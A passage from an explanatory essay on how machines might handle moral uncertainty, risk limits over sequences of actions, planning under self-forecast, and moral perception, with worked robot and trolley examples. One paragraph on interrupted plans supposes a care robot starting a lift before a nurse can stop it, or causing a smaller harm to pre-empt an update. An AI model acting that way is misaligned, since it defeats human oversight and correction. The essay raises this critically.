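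This solves the scale problem but has two flaws, which appear in versions of the trolley problem. If there is only one decision, each program casts all its votes for the action its theory ranks highest, so the theory with the higher credence wins whether two people or two hundred are on the track. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row and the second one's stakes were unknown, the programs learned to use fewer votes on minor decisions, so the stakes began to affect the outcome.

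Nash voting's other flaw is that it rarely selects a compromise. Suppose the agent can push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people or let it hit ten. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the rule-based theory counts only harm the agent causes and treats pushing as especially bad. Diverting is second best under both theories, but Nash voting almost never selects it.

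The second method, variance voting, removes tactical voting. The agent rescales the theories' values to have the same average spread, then weights them by credence. With equal credences and only this decision, the sums are as follows.

| Option | Utilitarian value | Rule-based value | Utilitarian, rescaled | Rule-based, rescaled | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | 0.83 | −1.37 | −0.27 |
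| Divert towards two | −2 | −1 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Let it hit ten | −10 | 0 | −1.41 | 0.98 | −0.21 |

Variance voting picks the compromise, but adding an option that no theory favours can change its result. In the ordinary switch case, with one person on the side track and ten on the main track, an agent making a single decision diverts the trolley if utilitarianism has more than half the credence. Suppose the agent could also press a "doomsday" button, worth −300 to the utilitarian theory and −10 to the rule-based one. Neither theory would ever favour pressing it, but its presence widens the utilitarian scale so much that the difference between one victim and ten almost vanishes. The agent then diverts the trolley only if utilitarianism has more than 77% of the credence.

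A programmer could delete the button, since it is worse than the other options under both theories, but Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that this fix covers subtler cases. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a voting method without randomness cannot have all of three attractive properties: no single theory always decides the outcome, an option never beats one that every theory ranks higher, and irrelevant options don't affect the result, which is the property variance voting lacks.

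When an agent makes a sequence of choices, the value a moral theory assigns to an action depends on what the agent does afterwards, which the other theories will also influence. The programs therefore have to estimate each action's value assuming the agent will keep following the compromise policy. Philosophers of moral uncertainty had mostly ignored this complication.

### Hypothetical retrospection for policies

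Kolker and colleagues replace credences in moral theories with a ranking. Stakeholders may rank one theory above another, or rank them equally if they are unsure. The planner then applies hypothetical retrospection to whole policies. It constructs an argument for each policy from the standpoint of the end of every history that the policy could produce.

Suppose Hal's planner uses utilitarianism and a rule against stealing, ranked equally. Non-acceptability counts each history once for every theory that condemns it. The rule condemns every history that includes a theft, because Hal could have chosen never to steal. Utilitarianism condemns a history if a policy with a higher expected value could have led to a better one.

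| Policy | Hal survives | Carla survives | Expected value | Condemned by utilitarianism | Condemned by the rule | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal now | 0.75 | 0.75 | −5 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Wait, then steal | 0.30 | 0.90 | −8 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 1.16 |
| Wait both hours | 0.16 | 1 | −8.4 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 |

The published example compares only the first and last policies and gives them the same scores as here, 1 and 0.84. The middle policy's score of 0.76 follows from the same definitions. It is the chance that at least one person dies, since stealing at once could have saved both and had better odds.

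The planner therefore chooses waiting, although this gives Hal a 16% chance of survival, compared with 75% if he steals. Because the score ignores how bad an outcome is, changing −10 to −1,000 would make no difference. If the delivery were ten hours away, Hal would almost certainly die waiting, but the planner would still choose it because waiting would score 0.9999 and stealing would score 1.

The ranking of the theories can reverse this. If utilitarianism ranks above the rule, the planner disregards the fact that stealing breaks the rule, and stealing at once scores 0. If the rule ranks higher, waiting scores 0. The planner has to weigh the theories against each other only when they rank equally. It then compares probabilities of being condemned, which seems a poor measure when one theory is concerned with deaths and the other with a burglary.

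With utilitarianism alone, the planner always chooses the policy with the highest expected value, for the same reason that the 2023 program always chooses the action with the highest expected value. The objections to expected value therefore apply equally to the planner.

### A larger version of the case

Kolker and colleagues tested the planner on a longer version with 286 combinations of state and time. The delivery is 200 minutes away, and the planner chooses an action every ten minutes. Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying at each step without insulin and a 0.2 chance of being arrested on his way to Carla's house. He can leave money for her, and a large sum has a 0.7 chance of covering the cost. Carla has a 0.1 chance of dying at each step without her insulin.

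The planner first discards any policy if another is better on one consideration and at least as good on the rest. It then compares the remaining policies by their arguments. In the test, one theory counts only Hal's welfare and another counts only Carla's.

| Theories | What Hal does | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, ranked equally | Steals | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare ranked first | Waits | 0 |
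| Hal's welfare ranked first | Steals | 0 |
| Both equally, plus a rule against stealing | Steals | 0.237 |
| A rule against stealing without compensation, ranked equally with Hal's welfare and above Carla's | Steals and leaves the large sum | 0.147 |

Stealing the insulin gives Hal the best prospects of any policy, so under the researchers' definitions, the theory about his welfare gives no grounds for objecting to it. The objections behind the 0.109 therefore have to come from outcomes that are worse for Carla. This conflicts with the researchers' suggestion that the number probably reflects outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway.

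Hal still steals after the rule is added, which is also odd because the same rule made him wait in the two-hour version. The rule seems to count for little because Hal will probably die before he can break it. Adding it raises the score by 0.128, which is exactly the chance that he survives two steps and avoids arrest (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8). Someone who objects to burglary on principle is unlikely to accept Hal's low chance of survival as a reason to give the rule less weight.

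Each run took between 44 and 59 milliseconds on a laptop, which would be fast enough for many robots, but the problem is tiny. Non-acceptability depends on how whole policies compare, so the planner cannot work backwards and keep one best action per state. The number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and the researchers expect time and memory to do the same. They recommend the current method for small problems that need careful ethical scrutiny. For larger ones, they suggest looking only a few steps ahead or sampling histories at random.

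### Promises and other facts about the past

In a Markov decision process, the best action doesn't depend on how the agent reached its present state, but that history often matters morally. The home-care robot might find two residents on the floor in identical kitchens, having promised only one of them not to call the family. If a state includes only the positions of people and furniture, both situations are the same state, and the robot has to treat both residents the same way.

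The standard remedy is to add the relevant history to the state. "On the floor, promise made" and "on the floor, no promise" become separate states, and the robot can act differently in each. The larger insulin problem needs a similar addition, because whether a theft is acceptable under the compensation rule depends on whether Hal has left money. Singh and colleagues gave their agents a running total for the same reason. An agent with one violation left in its budget may have a different best move from an agent in the same place that has used up its budget.

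Each added yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so ten promises can multiply it by 1,024. Grandi and colleagues use a temporal logic that expresses values about the past compactly, but a planner still has to track whatever those values refer to.

A policy may need to depend on the time as well as the current state, even when nothing else about the past matters. Kolker and colleagues describe an investment system that can give to charity and then return to its earlier state. If its policy depends only on the state, the system must do the same thing on every return, so it either gives until the company is bankrupt or never gives. Their policies also depend on the time, so the system can donate for several rounds and then stop while it still has the money to do its job.

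### Adjusting confidence in a theory to the situation

A machine's credences are usually fixed before it starts work. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue that credences should change with the situation, and even from one action to another. They give four reasons: limited computing time, uncertainty about consequences, situations that existing rules did not foresee, and acts that go beyond what morality requires.

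In Szabo and Modgil's example, a small firefighting robot in a hospital can save one of two rooms. One contains an unconscious patient, and the other contains scarce insulin that could save many lives if a military blockade continues. The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a duty-based theory. But it has little time to predict how long the blockade will last, so its utilitarian judgement about the insulin is unreliable. For the insulin room only, Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply utilitarianism's credence by 0.1, which gives 0.06 against 0.4, or 0.13 and 0.87 when rescaled to sum to 1. For the patient's room, where the consequences are clear, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

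The robot then multiplies each theory's value for a room by the theory's credence for that room. This can lead the robot to choose an option that is worse according to every theory, as in another of the paper's examples, which has two versions of utilitarianism.

| | Value of left room | Credence for left room | Value of right room | Credence for right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.13 |
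| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted total | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

Both theories favour the left room, but the right room has the higher total. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with a broad class of methods, and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within groups reverses when the groups are combined. They give the example of the University of California, Berkeley, which in 1973 admitted a larger share of male applicants than of female applicants, although four of its six largest departments admitted women at a higher rate. They think the result shows a limitation of methods that ignore context, and not necessarily a fault in their own method.

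The comparison seems to count against them. At Berkeley, the department figures showed more accurately how departments treated women, and the combined figure was misleading. By the same reasoning, the robot should follow the two theories, which both rank the left room higher.

The reversal also depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. Two-level utilitarianism gives both rooms high values, and the right room benefits because that theory has more weight there. Subtracting 3 from both of the theory's values doesn't change how it ranks the rooms, but the totals become 1 for the left room and 0 for the right. Such a shift could never change the decision with ordinary credences, which are the same for every action. The proposal therefore needs the theories' values to share a meaningful zero as well as a common scale.

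A utilitarian could object earlier in the argument, to lowering confidence in the theory because a forecast is shaky. This treats doubt about the facts as doubt about morality. How long the blockade will last is uncertainty about outcomes, which utilitarianism already accounts for in the probability that the insulin will be needed. The best reply is that a robot in a burning building may have no time to work out a decent probability, and a crude discount is better than acting on a bad forecast. But that is a reason to distrust the robot's calculation, and it would apply even if everyone were certain that utilitarianism was true.

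## When acceptable steps make an unacceptable course of action

Suppose the home-care robot helps its resident from her bed to her chair, and each lift has a 1% chance of injuring her. If the lifts are independent, the chance of at least one injury in *n* lifts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which comes to 63% after 100 lifts. A program that checks each lift separately finds only a 1% risk each time and never reports a problem.

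Expected value handles this, since a hundred lifts cause one injury on average and so have a hundred times the expected harm of one lift. The problem arises for moral constraints that have a cut-off for risk.

### Thresholds and pairs of acts

Jackson and Smith's example of the two skiers showed that a threshold can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both. Suppose a rule requires at least 95% confidence that no innocent person will be harmed. Two independent acts that each have a 96% chance of harming no innocent person are permitted individually, but doing both is forbidden because the chance that neither causes such harm is 92.16%. Thresholds therefore violate a principle that Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": if it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, then it is right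 to do both.

The words "whether or not" exclude acts that interfere with each other. A bomb-disposal officer might be able to defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but set it off by cutting both. Neither cut is right whether or not the officer makes the other, so this case is not a counterexample to the principle. The skiers are a counterexample, because shooting one does not change how dangerous or guilty the other is.

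One reply is to apply the threshold to the whole course of action, so that the first act can make the second one wrong. Huemer tests this on criminal trials. Suppose the courts may not run more than a 5% risk of punishing an innocent person, and each person they convict has only a 0.005% chance of being innocent. By the 1,026th conviction, the chance that at least one was wrongful would pass 5%, and the courts would have to stop convicting people.

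It is also unclear whose acts count as part of the course of action. If every jury's convictions count, the standard of proof rises with each trial in the country. If only a jury's own convictions count, a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% confidence in its next case, while a new jury would need 95%. Two defendants could then get different verdicts on the same evidence.

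A designer could instead set a risk budget and divide it among actions in advance. To stay under 5% over 100 lifts, the robot could accept a risk of about 0.05% per lift. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, objects that a lifetime budget would forbid one person to take a risk that another may take, just because the first had used up more of their budget. A robot that had used up its budget moving furniture would not be allowed to help the resident up from the floor. A budget that resets every day avoids this problem, but a 5% risk each day adds up to a 51% risk over two weeks.

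Ignoring very small risks does not help either. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this "discounting" and notes that it makes absolutist theories usable in practice. But if a robot ignores a one-in-ten-thousand risk of injuring someone on each lift, it has a 63% chance of injuring at least one person over ten thousand lifts.

Tarsney himself argues that duty-based theories should judge only single choices. He notes that these theories forbid a lie now even if it would prevent five later lies by the same person, and infers that they do not add up wrongs across choices. On this view, the marksman may shoot both skiers, even with one bullet, because he is deciding about each skier separately. But if he can only shoot both or neither, he is making a single choice and the risk exceeds the threshold, so he may not shoot. Whether he may save all twenty people then depends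 on whether he has an extra option that he would not use, which Tarsney admits is very counterintuitive.

He also argues that absolutists cannot avoid paying some such price. Consider the following chain of claims.

1. One person may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others.
2. A thousand people may each do this, with different potential victims, although at least one innocent person will almost certainly die (the probability is about 0.99996).
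3. One person may take the same thousand risks over a lifetime.
4. That person may take them all at once.
5. That person may carry out a thousand separate decisions by pressing one button.
6. That person may press the button as a single decision, with no way to take the risks separately.
7. That person may press it if exactly ten innocent people are certain to die.
8. That person may press it knowing the ten people's names.

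The last claim allows someone to kill ten known innocent people to save 10,000, so an absolutist has to reject one of the steps. Tarsney thinks step 6 is the least bad place to stop. But it is hard to see why the number of buttons should matter so much, and the chain seems to be a better argument against absolute constraints than for stopping at step 6.

Huemer would give up absolute constraints and weigh each possible violation by its probability. A hundred 1% risks then count as much as one certain violation, and the puzzle of two acceptable steps making an unacceptable pair does not arise.

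### Many copies of one system

When a company sells the same robot to thousands of homes, one design decision determines thousands of later choices. Thoma (2022) argues in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that the right attitude to risk can depend on whether one considers a single machine or all of them.

In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will save one person for certain, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. A human coordinator could reasonably choose the certain rescue. But a designer who sets the rule for 100 such cases is choosing between saving 100 lives for certain and saving 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

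Thoma's other example is a car that approaches someone stumbling at the roadside. Staying in lane has a 0.3% chance of killing that person, and changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. A cautious driver might stay in lane to rule out two deaths. But over 100,000 such choices, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. The chance that changing lanes every time would kill more than 250 is only about 0.7%.

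Thoma thinks that designers have to pick one of these viewpoints, and that both have serious drawbacks. If each machine acts for its user, it should be able to be as cautious as the user, but the fleet will almost certainly do worse overall. If it acts for the designer or regulator, it should maximize expected value. Users then live with the results of choices they would have rejected, and companies or governments take over decisions that individuals used to make.

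The near-certainty of a better total depends on Thoma's assumption that the cases are independent. Copies of one program share its errors, so they may fail together. In the extreme case, one hidden fact might determine the outcome of all 100 rescues, and the gamble would save either 300 people or nobody. Caution would then be as reasonable for the designer as for the coordinator.

A threshold on the chance of any harm also works badly for a fleet. Suppose that each of 10,000 robots has a one-in-a-million chance per day of seriously injuring someone. The chance of at least one injury in a year is 97%, so almost any threshold would forbid the whole fleet, although a single robot would pass easily. A limit on injuries per robot per year makes more sense because it does not become stricter as the fleet grows.

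### Acting on a forecast of one's own behaviour

An early step may be worth taking only if the agent goes on to take the later ones. The philosopher Holly Smith introduced the standard example, Professor Procrastinate, in 1978, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) discusses it at length. In the example, a student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk.

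| What the professor does | What the student gets |
|---|---|
| Accepts and writes the review | A first-rate job offer |
| Declines, so the student asks someone else | A second-rate job offer |
| Accepts and does not write the review | No job offer |

The professor is able to write the review. But if she accepted, she would freely choose not to write it.

Possibilism holds that people ought to take whichever step is part of the best course of action open to them, so the professor ought to accept. Actualism holds that they ought to take whichever step would turn out best given how they would actually behave afterwards, so she ought to decline.

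The main objection to possibilism is that following its advice can bring about the worst outcome. If the student would die without a job offer, possibilism still implies that the professor ought to accept, although accepting would lead to the student's death. Possibilists reply that she has a further, conditional obligation to decline if she is not going to write the review. They can also agree that a friend should advise her to decline. Fred Feldman compares this to directing a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right, even though he ought to.

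Actualism seems to let people escape their obligations by having bad characters. It can even recommend serious wrongs. Suppose a murderer could easily kill nobody today or tomorrow, but will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualism implies that he should kill one today. Possibilism can be too lenient as well. Suppose Andy can spend tonight playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer. He could give money to charity tomorrow either way, but he will only give if he reads Singer. Possibilism permits the video games, since he could still give afterwards.

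Securitism is an intermediate view on which an option counts only if the agent's present intentions can ensure that she carries it out. If the professor would fail to write the review no matter what she resolved today, she should decline. If she would fail only because she would accept while intending to break her promise, she should accept and write the review, since she can form a better intention.

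But securitism still allows terrible acts when a person's future conduct is beyond their present control. In a case based on one by Jacob Ross, kidnappers will corrupt Sally's character. The best she can secure now is that she kills one person in five years instead of two, although when the time comes she will be able to avoid killing anyone. Securitism therefore prescribes the one killing now but forbids it when she is about to do it. Ross's own version avoids this by requiring her to meet the standard that will apply at each later time.

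Travis Timmerman and Yishai Cohen defend a hybrid view with two kinds of "ought". Under the moral "ought", people should follow the best course they could take. Under the practical "ought", which takes their failings into account, they may have to do wrong now to prevent themselves from doing something worse later. The view doesn't settle which "ought" takes priority, but it lets people plan for their failings without excusing them.

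### A machine that may not finish its plan

Suppose the robot is about to use a hoist to move its resident to her chair, and someone might press the emergency stop halfway. Reaching the chair is worth 10, staying in bed is worth 0, and hanging in the hoist until help arrives is worth −30. If the probability of a stop is *q*, starting the lift has an expected value of 10(1 − *q*) − 30*q*, or 10 − 40*q*. The robot should start only if *q* is below 25%.

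Possibilists and actualists can agree on this calculation. Possibilism concerns what an agent could do, and a robot cannot finish a lift with its power off. The same applies if a nurse overrides the robot, because the robot does not control the nurse's choice.

It is less clear how to treat a software update that changes the robot's rules between steps. If the updated program is a different agent, its behaviour is one more fact to predict. If it is the same agent, possibilism implies that the robot should start any plan the updated program could complete, even if it would not. Securitism seems to be a better guide, because the present program can rarely control what the updated one will do.

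Ordinary planning software is closer to possibilism, because it works backwards on the assumption that the machine will choose the best action in every later state. Ecoffet and Lehman's voting programs are more actualist, because they evaluate each action by what the agent's compromise policy will do afterwards.

Such a forecast can also be dangerous. If the robot expects a nurse to stop the lift, it may calculate that it should start before she arrives. If it expects a harmful update, it may find a reason to do a smaller harm first, as the murderer does. Actualism offers no general objection to either choice, so designers would need a separate rule against evading human control. They should also not treat the robot's faults as permanent when they can repair them. If it tends to abandon lifts halfway, correcting that fault is better than teaching it to refuse lifts.

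### Three ways to follow a plan

Even an agent with no bad habits may abandon a plan because its own rules favour something else later. Suppose the robot has to get its resident to an eye appointment and may not run more than a 5% risk of a serious fall. It can book a taxi or walk with her over a footbridge, which has a 10% chance of being icy. If the bridge is icy, crossing it carries a 40% chance of a fall, and turning back means she misses the appointment. The values below leave out the harm of a fall, which the limit is meant to cover.

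| Course of action | Value if clear | Value if icy | Expected value | Risk of a fall at the outset | Risk of a fall once they find ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the taxi | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | Does not arise |
| Walk, and cross even if icy | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4% | 40% |
| Walk, and turn back if icy | 10 | −20 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

At the outset, the policy of crossing whatever happens has a risk of 0.1 × 0.4, or 4%, which is within the limit. At an icy bridge, the same policy has a risk of 40%, eight times the limit. Philosophers distinguish three ways of dealing with such a change, using terms from Edward McClennen's work on choice over time.

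A myopic chooser picks the plan that looks best now without considering whether it will carry the plan out. It sets off intending to cross, applies the limit again at the bridge and turns back if there is ice. On average it gets 7, which is worse than taking the taxi, and neither option carries any risk of a fall.

A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will do later and picks the best plan it will actually follow. It knows it would turn back, so it compares 7 with 8 and books the taxi.

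A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and sticks to it. It walks, crosses even on ice and gets 10. The defence of this choice is that the plan was acceptable at the start and already allowed for ice. But the average risk was acceptable because the bridge might have been clear. Now that the robot has found ice, the resident faces a 40% chance of a fall. Sticking to a plan makes more sense when it means keeping a promise than when it exposes someone to a danger the robot can still avoid.

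The conflict comes from the limit. If the robot instead subtracted a penalty of *w* for a fall, it would prefer crossing on ice to turning back whenever 10 − 0.4*w* was greater than −20, or *w* was below 75. This comparison has the same result at home and at the bridge, so all three choosers would act alike.

### Limits at the start and at every step

A limit that applies only at the start allows the robot to cross the ice. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, found the same problem in standard planning methods for agents that cannot see the true state of the world. In their example, a rover must go through one of two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and rocks would cause damage with a cost of 10. Its expected cost is therefore 5, which is also the limit. A sensor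 that is right 80% of the time then reports rocks, which raises the expected cost of tunnel A to 8.

The best policy under the original limit still takes tunnel A. A report of no rocks would have lowered the expected cost to 2, and the two reports are equally likely, so the average at the start was exactly 5. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". If the rover plans again after the report, it chooses tunnel B, but by then it has lost the advantage of choosing B at the start, much as the myopic robot loses its chance to take a taxi.

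Their solution sets a limit at every point the agent could reach. At each one, the expected cost so far plus the expected cost still to come must stay within the original limit. If any policy can satisfy this, at least one of the best policies makes no random choices. Under a limit on average cost, by contrast, the policy might have Hal toss a coin to decide whether to steal Carla's insulin.

The table compares this method with a leading method that applies the limit only at the start.

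| Test problem | Reward with a limit at the start | Runs that broke the limit later | Reward with a limit at every point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small version of the cave | 12.00 | 51% | 10.00 |
| Larger set of tunnels | 1.61 | 50% | 1.03 |
| Collecting rock samples, medium version | 11.98 | 41% | 11.77 |
| Collecting rock samples, large version | 10.78 | 36% | 6.61 |

The new method never broke the later limits. It earned 2% to 39% less reward, but some of that loss may come from a slower search rather than the stricter limit. When the limit was set too high to matter, the new method still earned only 15.3 on the medium rock problem, compared with 24.0 for the old method. In the small cave, starting with the old method and replanning at each step earned 6.12, compared with 10.00 for a limit at every point.

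*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) offers a mathematical defence of limits that bind only at the start. Moshe Haviv had complained that the best policy under a constraint may stop being best partway through. The paper replies that the policy remains best for a problem with a modified constraint. At the icy bridge, the modified limit would be 0.05 ÷ 0.1, or 50%, because the other branch uses none of the allowance. Crossing at 40% is then consistent with the original plan. But this only describes what a resolute chooser does, and a resident on the ice could fairly ask why her limit had risen from 5% to 50%.

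A limit at every step has its own problem, because it can rule out ordinary actions over rare emergencies. Any walk has some tiny chance of leading to a heart attack, after which every available action might carry more than a 5% risk of death. Strictly applied, the limit would forbid the walk because of that possibility, and staying at home for the same reason. A sensible version needs an exception like the one in Geisslinger's driving planner, which picks the least risky path when every path exceeds the limit.

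A designer also cannot apply a separate limit at each step and ignore the total. In an example from *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025), a system must achieve an average score of at least 0.5 on some requirement. Half the time, it lands by chance in a state where it scores 0 whatever it does. Otherwise, it can score 1 and earn no reward, or score 0.5 and earn a reward. A program that checks only whether it can score 0.5 in its current state takes the reward, and its overall average falls to 0.25. To average 0.5, it has to score 1 whenever it can and forgo the reward.

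A risk budget that resets every day has the same flaw. One remedy is to carry the remaining allowance forward as part of the state. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) calls this allowance the "risk-to-go".

The choice of limit should depend on what it protects. A limit at the start may be enough for wear on a rover's wheels, if the owner cares only about the average over many trips. A limit that protects a person should usually apply at every step as well, because it matters most when the danger is immediate. On the walk to the eye appointment, a limit at every step means paying for the taxi.

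## What it is to perceive morally relevant features

A limit on the risk of a fall protects the resident on the footbridge only if the robot notices the ice. A sensor can measure ice, but fear is harder to measure. Suppose the bridge is dry and the resident, frightened, stops talking halfway across and grips the rail with both hands. A rule against ignoring distress won't help her if the robot registers only that she is walking more slowly.

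A morally relevant feature is a fact about a situation that counts for or against some action. Moral perception, also called moral sensitivity, is the ability to pick out such features. Philosophers call a feature salient when it stands out to someone as important.

### People who miss what matters

Lawrence Blum argued in *Moral Perception and Particularity* (1994) that moral philosophers had concentrated on rules and choices and paid little attention to how people come to see a situation as a moral one. Good reasoning and strict principles "may be for naught" if a person misperceives the situation.

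In one of Blum's cases, John and Joan are sitting on a subway train while a woman stands nearby with two full shopping bags. Both see her, but only Joan is aware that she is uncomfortable. John need not be selfish, since he might offer the woman his seat at once if somebody pointed out her discomfort.

Blum's other cases show different ways of missing something morally relevant. Theresa, an administrator, knows that an employee has a painful leg condition and accepts that the company must make allowances for it, but she underrates what the pain is doing to him and offers too little. Tim, who is white, is relieved when a taxi stops for him. He saw the driver pass a black woman and her daughter just before, but he doesn't put the events together and see that they may amount to discrimination. Better eyesight would not help either of them, because they already have the relevant facts.

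Most moral perception is so routine that people don't notice they are doing it. *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* gives the example of a parent who feels a child shivering and quickly wraps the child up.

Perceiving morally relevant features can also take deliberate effort. *The Idea of Perfection*, an essay in The Yale Review by the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, describes a mother, M, who thinks her son has married beneath him. M finds her daughter-in-law, D, unpolished, rude and juvenile, but always behaves perfectly towards her. Later M tells herself that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and decides to look again. She gradually comes to see D as spontaneous rather than undignified, and as delightfully youthful rather than tiresomely juvenile. Murdoch supposes that D has emigrated or died, so that nothing in D's behaviour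 can explain the change in M's view.

Murdoch was attacking the view that morality consists of inspecting one's options neutrally and then choosing, which she compared to a visit to a shop. M makes no new choice about how to act, yet Murdoch thinks M has done something morally good by trying to see D "justly or lovingly". M describes the same facts about D in new words, and words like "rude" and "spontaneous" already contain a judgement. This is a problem for anyone who labels data for a machine, because a programmer who records D's manner as rude has settled part of the moral question before the program runs.

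Murdoch admits that M might be deluding herself and that it can be hard to tell. She offers no test for this, but M identifies particular things that could be distorting her view. A machine's designers could likewise identify what might be distorting the views of the people who label its data. *And Then the Hammer Broke* (2024) applies Murdoch's ideas to computer vision, using her term "distorted vision" for a way of thinking about a scene that misses its salient moral features or distracts from them.

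### Virtue as a sensitivity

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, gives perception a larger role than most philosophers do. On his account, to be kind is to be reliably sensitive to what situations require by way of kindness. But someone who noticed only people's feelings would do the wrong thing when sparing one person's feelings would violate another's rights. Kindness therefore also needs the sensitivity that belongs to fairness, and McDowell concludes that the virtues are all aspects of a single ability to recognise what a situation requires. On this view, a robot that was excellent at detecting distress but noticed nothing else would not count as kind.

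Suppose someone is about to leave for a party when she learns that a friend is in trouble and would welcome company. Either the party or her friend's trouble could move her to act. Which one she sees as salient reflects her moral outlook, and if it is her friend's trouble, she skips the party to keep her friend company. McDowell adds that a virtuous person doesn't always weigh reasons against each other. To someone with real courage, danger may be no reason to run away, because the reason to stay has "silenced" it. Most of the planners described earlier have no equivalent of silencing. A weighted sum always counts the danger, and a lexicographic ranking still uses it to break ties.

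McDowell also argues that nobody can reduce this sensitivity to a code, because however subtle the rules, applying them mechanically would sometimes strike the person who wrote them as wrong. He thinks there is still something for the virtuous person to get right without a rule, since even arithmetic depends on a shared sense of what counts as carrying on in the same way. He uses Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who is told to keep adding 2, does so correctly up to 1000, and continues with 1004 and 1008. The pupil's earlier answers were compatible with both this continuation and the correct one.

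Smith (2011), in *Perception and the myth of the moral given*, asks how people could pass on moral knowledge to their children if they can't put it into principles. McDowell's answer is that children learn from a few examples and some talk about why each one was right. Learning this way is remarkable, but working out an unstated formula from the same examples would be no less remarkable.

These arguments make it plausible that people can be morally perceptive without following rules, but some set of rules might still fit what such people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports a reply that compares moral perception to grammar, which has rules even though a fluent speaker can just see that a sentence is ungrammatical.

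Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, cite Aristotle's remark that the young lack practical wisdom because it takes experience of particular cases. They infer that a machine must learn from realistic data before it can act morally. But McDowell thinks a child can learn from a few examples only because the child shares a human nature and a way of life with the teacher. A machine may share neither, so it could learn something quite different from the same examples.

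### Rules of moral salience

Followers of Immanuel Kant need an account of perception for a different reason. Kant tests an action by asking whether the agent could will her maxim, the principle she is acting on, as a law for everyone. The test applies to the maxim as she understands it. If she doesn't notice that her joke is humiliating someone, her maxim is just to amuse her friends, and it passes the test.

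Barbara Herman's solution is that people bring "rules of moral salience" to Kant's test. They learn these rules growing up and use them to pick out features that call for moral attention, such as the fact that an act would injure or deceive somebody. The rules determine what an honest description of the action has to include, but they don't settle what to do. People then apply Kant's test to that description.

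In her Tanner Lectures, Herman develops a related idea, which she calls moral literacy. Metapsychology's review of her later book, *Moral Literacy*, explains that upbringing shapes both which features people notice and the terms they use to describe them. *Rethinking our Maxims* (2001) agrees that virtue requires trained habits of awareness, but argues that Kantians must then change their view of maxims and virtues more than they have realised.

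Herman's account is the easiest of these to implement in software because it separates finding the features from reaching the verdict. Its weakness is that it relies on upbringing to teach people which features matter. Children in a household that ignores its servants' wellbeing will learn that a servant's exhaustion is not worth mentioning, and maxims that leave it out will then pass Kant's test. A machine trained on that household's judgements would overlook the exhaustion too.

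### Can people literally see that an act is wrong?

Jennifer Wright writes that many philosophers hold that mature moral agents can see that an act is cruel. Robert Audi defends a literal version of this claim in a 2013 book on moral perception. In an example from Gilbert Harman, Jim turns a corner, sees some youths set fire to a cat and immediately judges that the act is wrong. On Audi's view, Jim can perceive the wrongness by perceiving the things that make the act wrong, such as the burning and the animal's pain. Similarly, people can see that a man is angry by seeing his flushed face and clenched jaw, even though anger, like wrongness, has no colour or shape.

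Critics reply that what seems like moral perception is only fast inference. Jim already believes that it is wrong to torture animals for fun, sees the youths doing so, and draws the conclusion too quickly to notice. Someone brought up to think of cats as vermin might watch the youths burn the same cat and see nothing wrong.

Audi answers that a belief can be based on something without being inferred from it. People recognise a friend by her features without reasoning from premises about the distance between her eyes. They had to learn her face, but that doesn't mean they infer who she is every time they see her. In the same way, Jim may be able to see the wrongness because of his upbringing, without using his upbringing as a premise in an argument.

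This reply seems fair as far as it goes, though it is hard to think of an observation that would settle the matter. In *Nussbaum on Moral Perception and the Priority of the Particular*, Hole raises a similar dilemma for Martha Nussbaum, who holds that people perceive moral particulars before principles. Such perception either involves inference or does not. If it does, it seems to need a general premise, and then the particulars no longer come first.

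A more practical difficulty for any perceptual view is that agents mostly have to judge actions before they happen. A robot deciding whether to lie to its resident can at most perceive present facts about her, such as her anxiety, and has to infer anything else that matters to the decision.

Little of the dispute over whether moral features are perceived or inferred matters for a machine. One program might label a scene "person in distress" using a neural network, and another might derive the label from written rules about posture and tears. If both are right equally often in the same range of situations, nobody needs to decide which really perceives distress. It does matter whether anyone can find the source of a mistake. People can read and correct a chain of inferences, but an immediate response has no steps to check. *Compassionate Understanding in Dementia Care* discusses this worry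 about human carers. Their moral perception becomes automatic with skill, but their sense of their own authority may affect what they think a resident needs.

### Features that change direction

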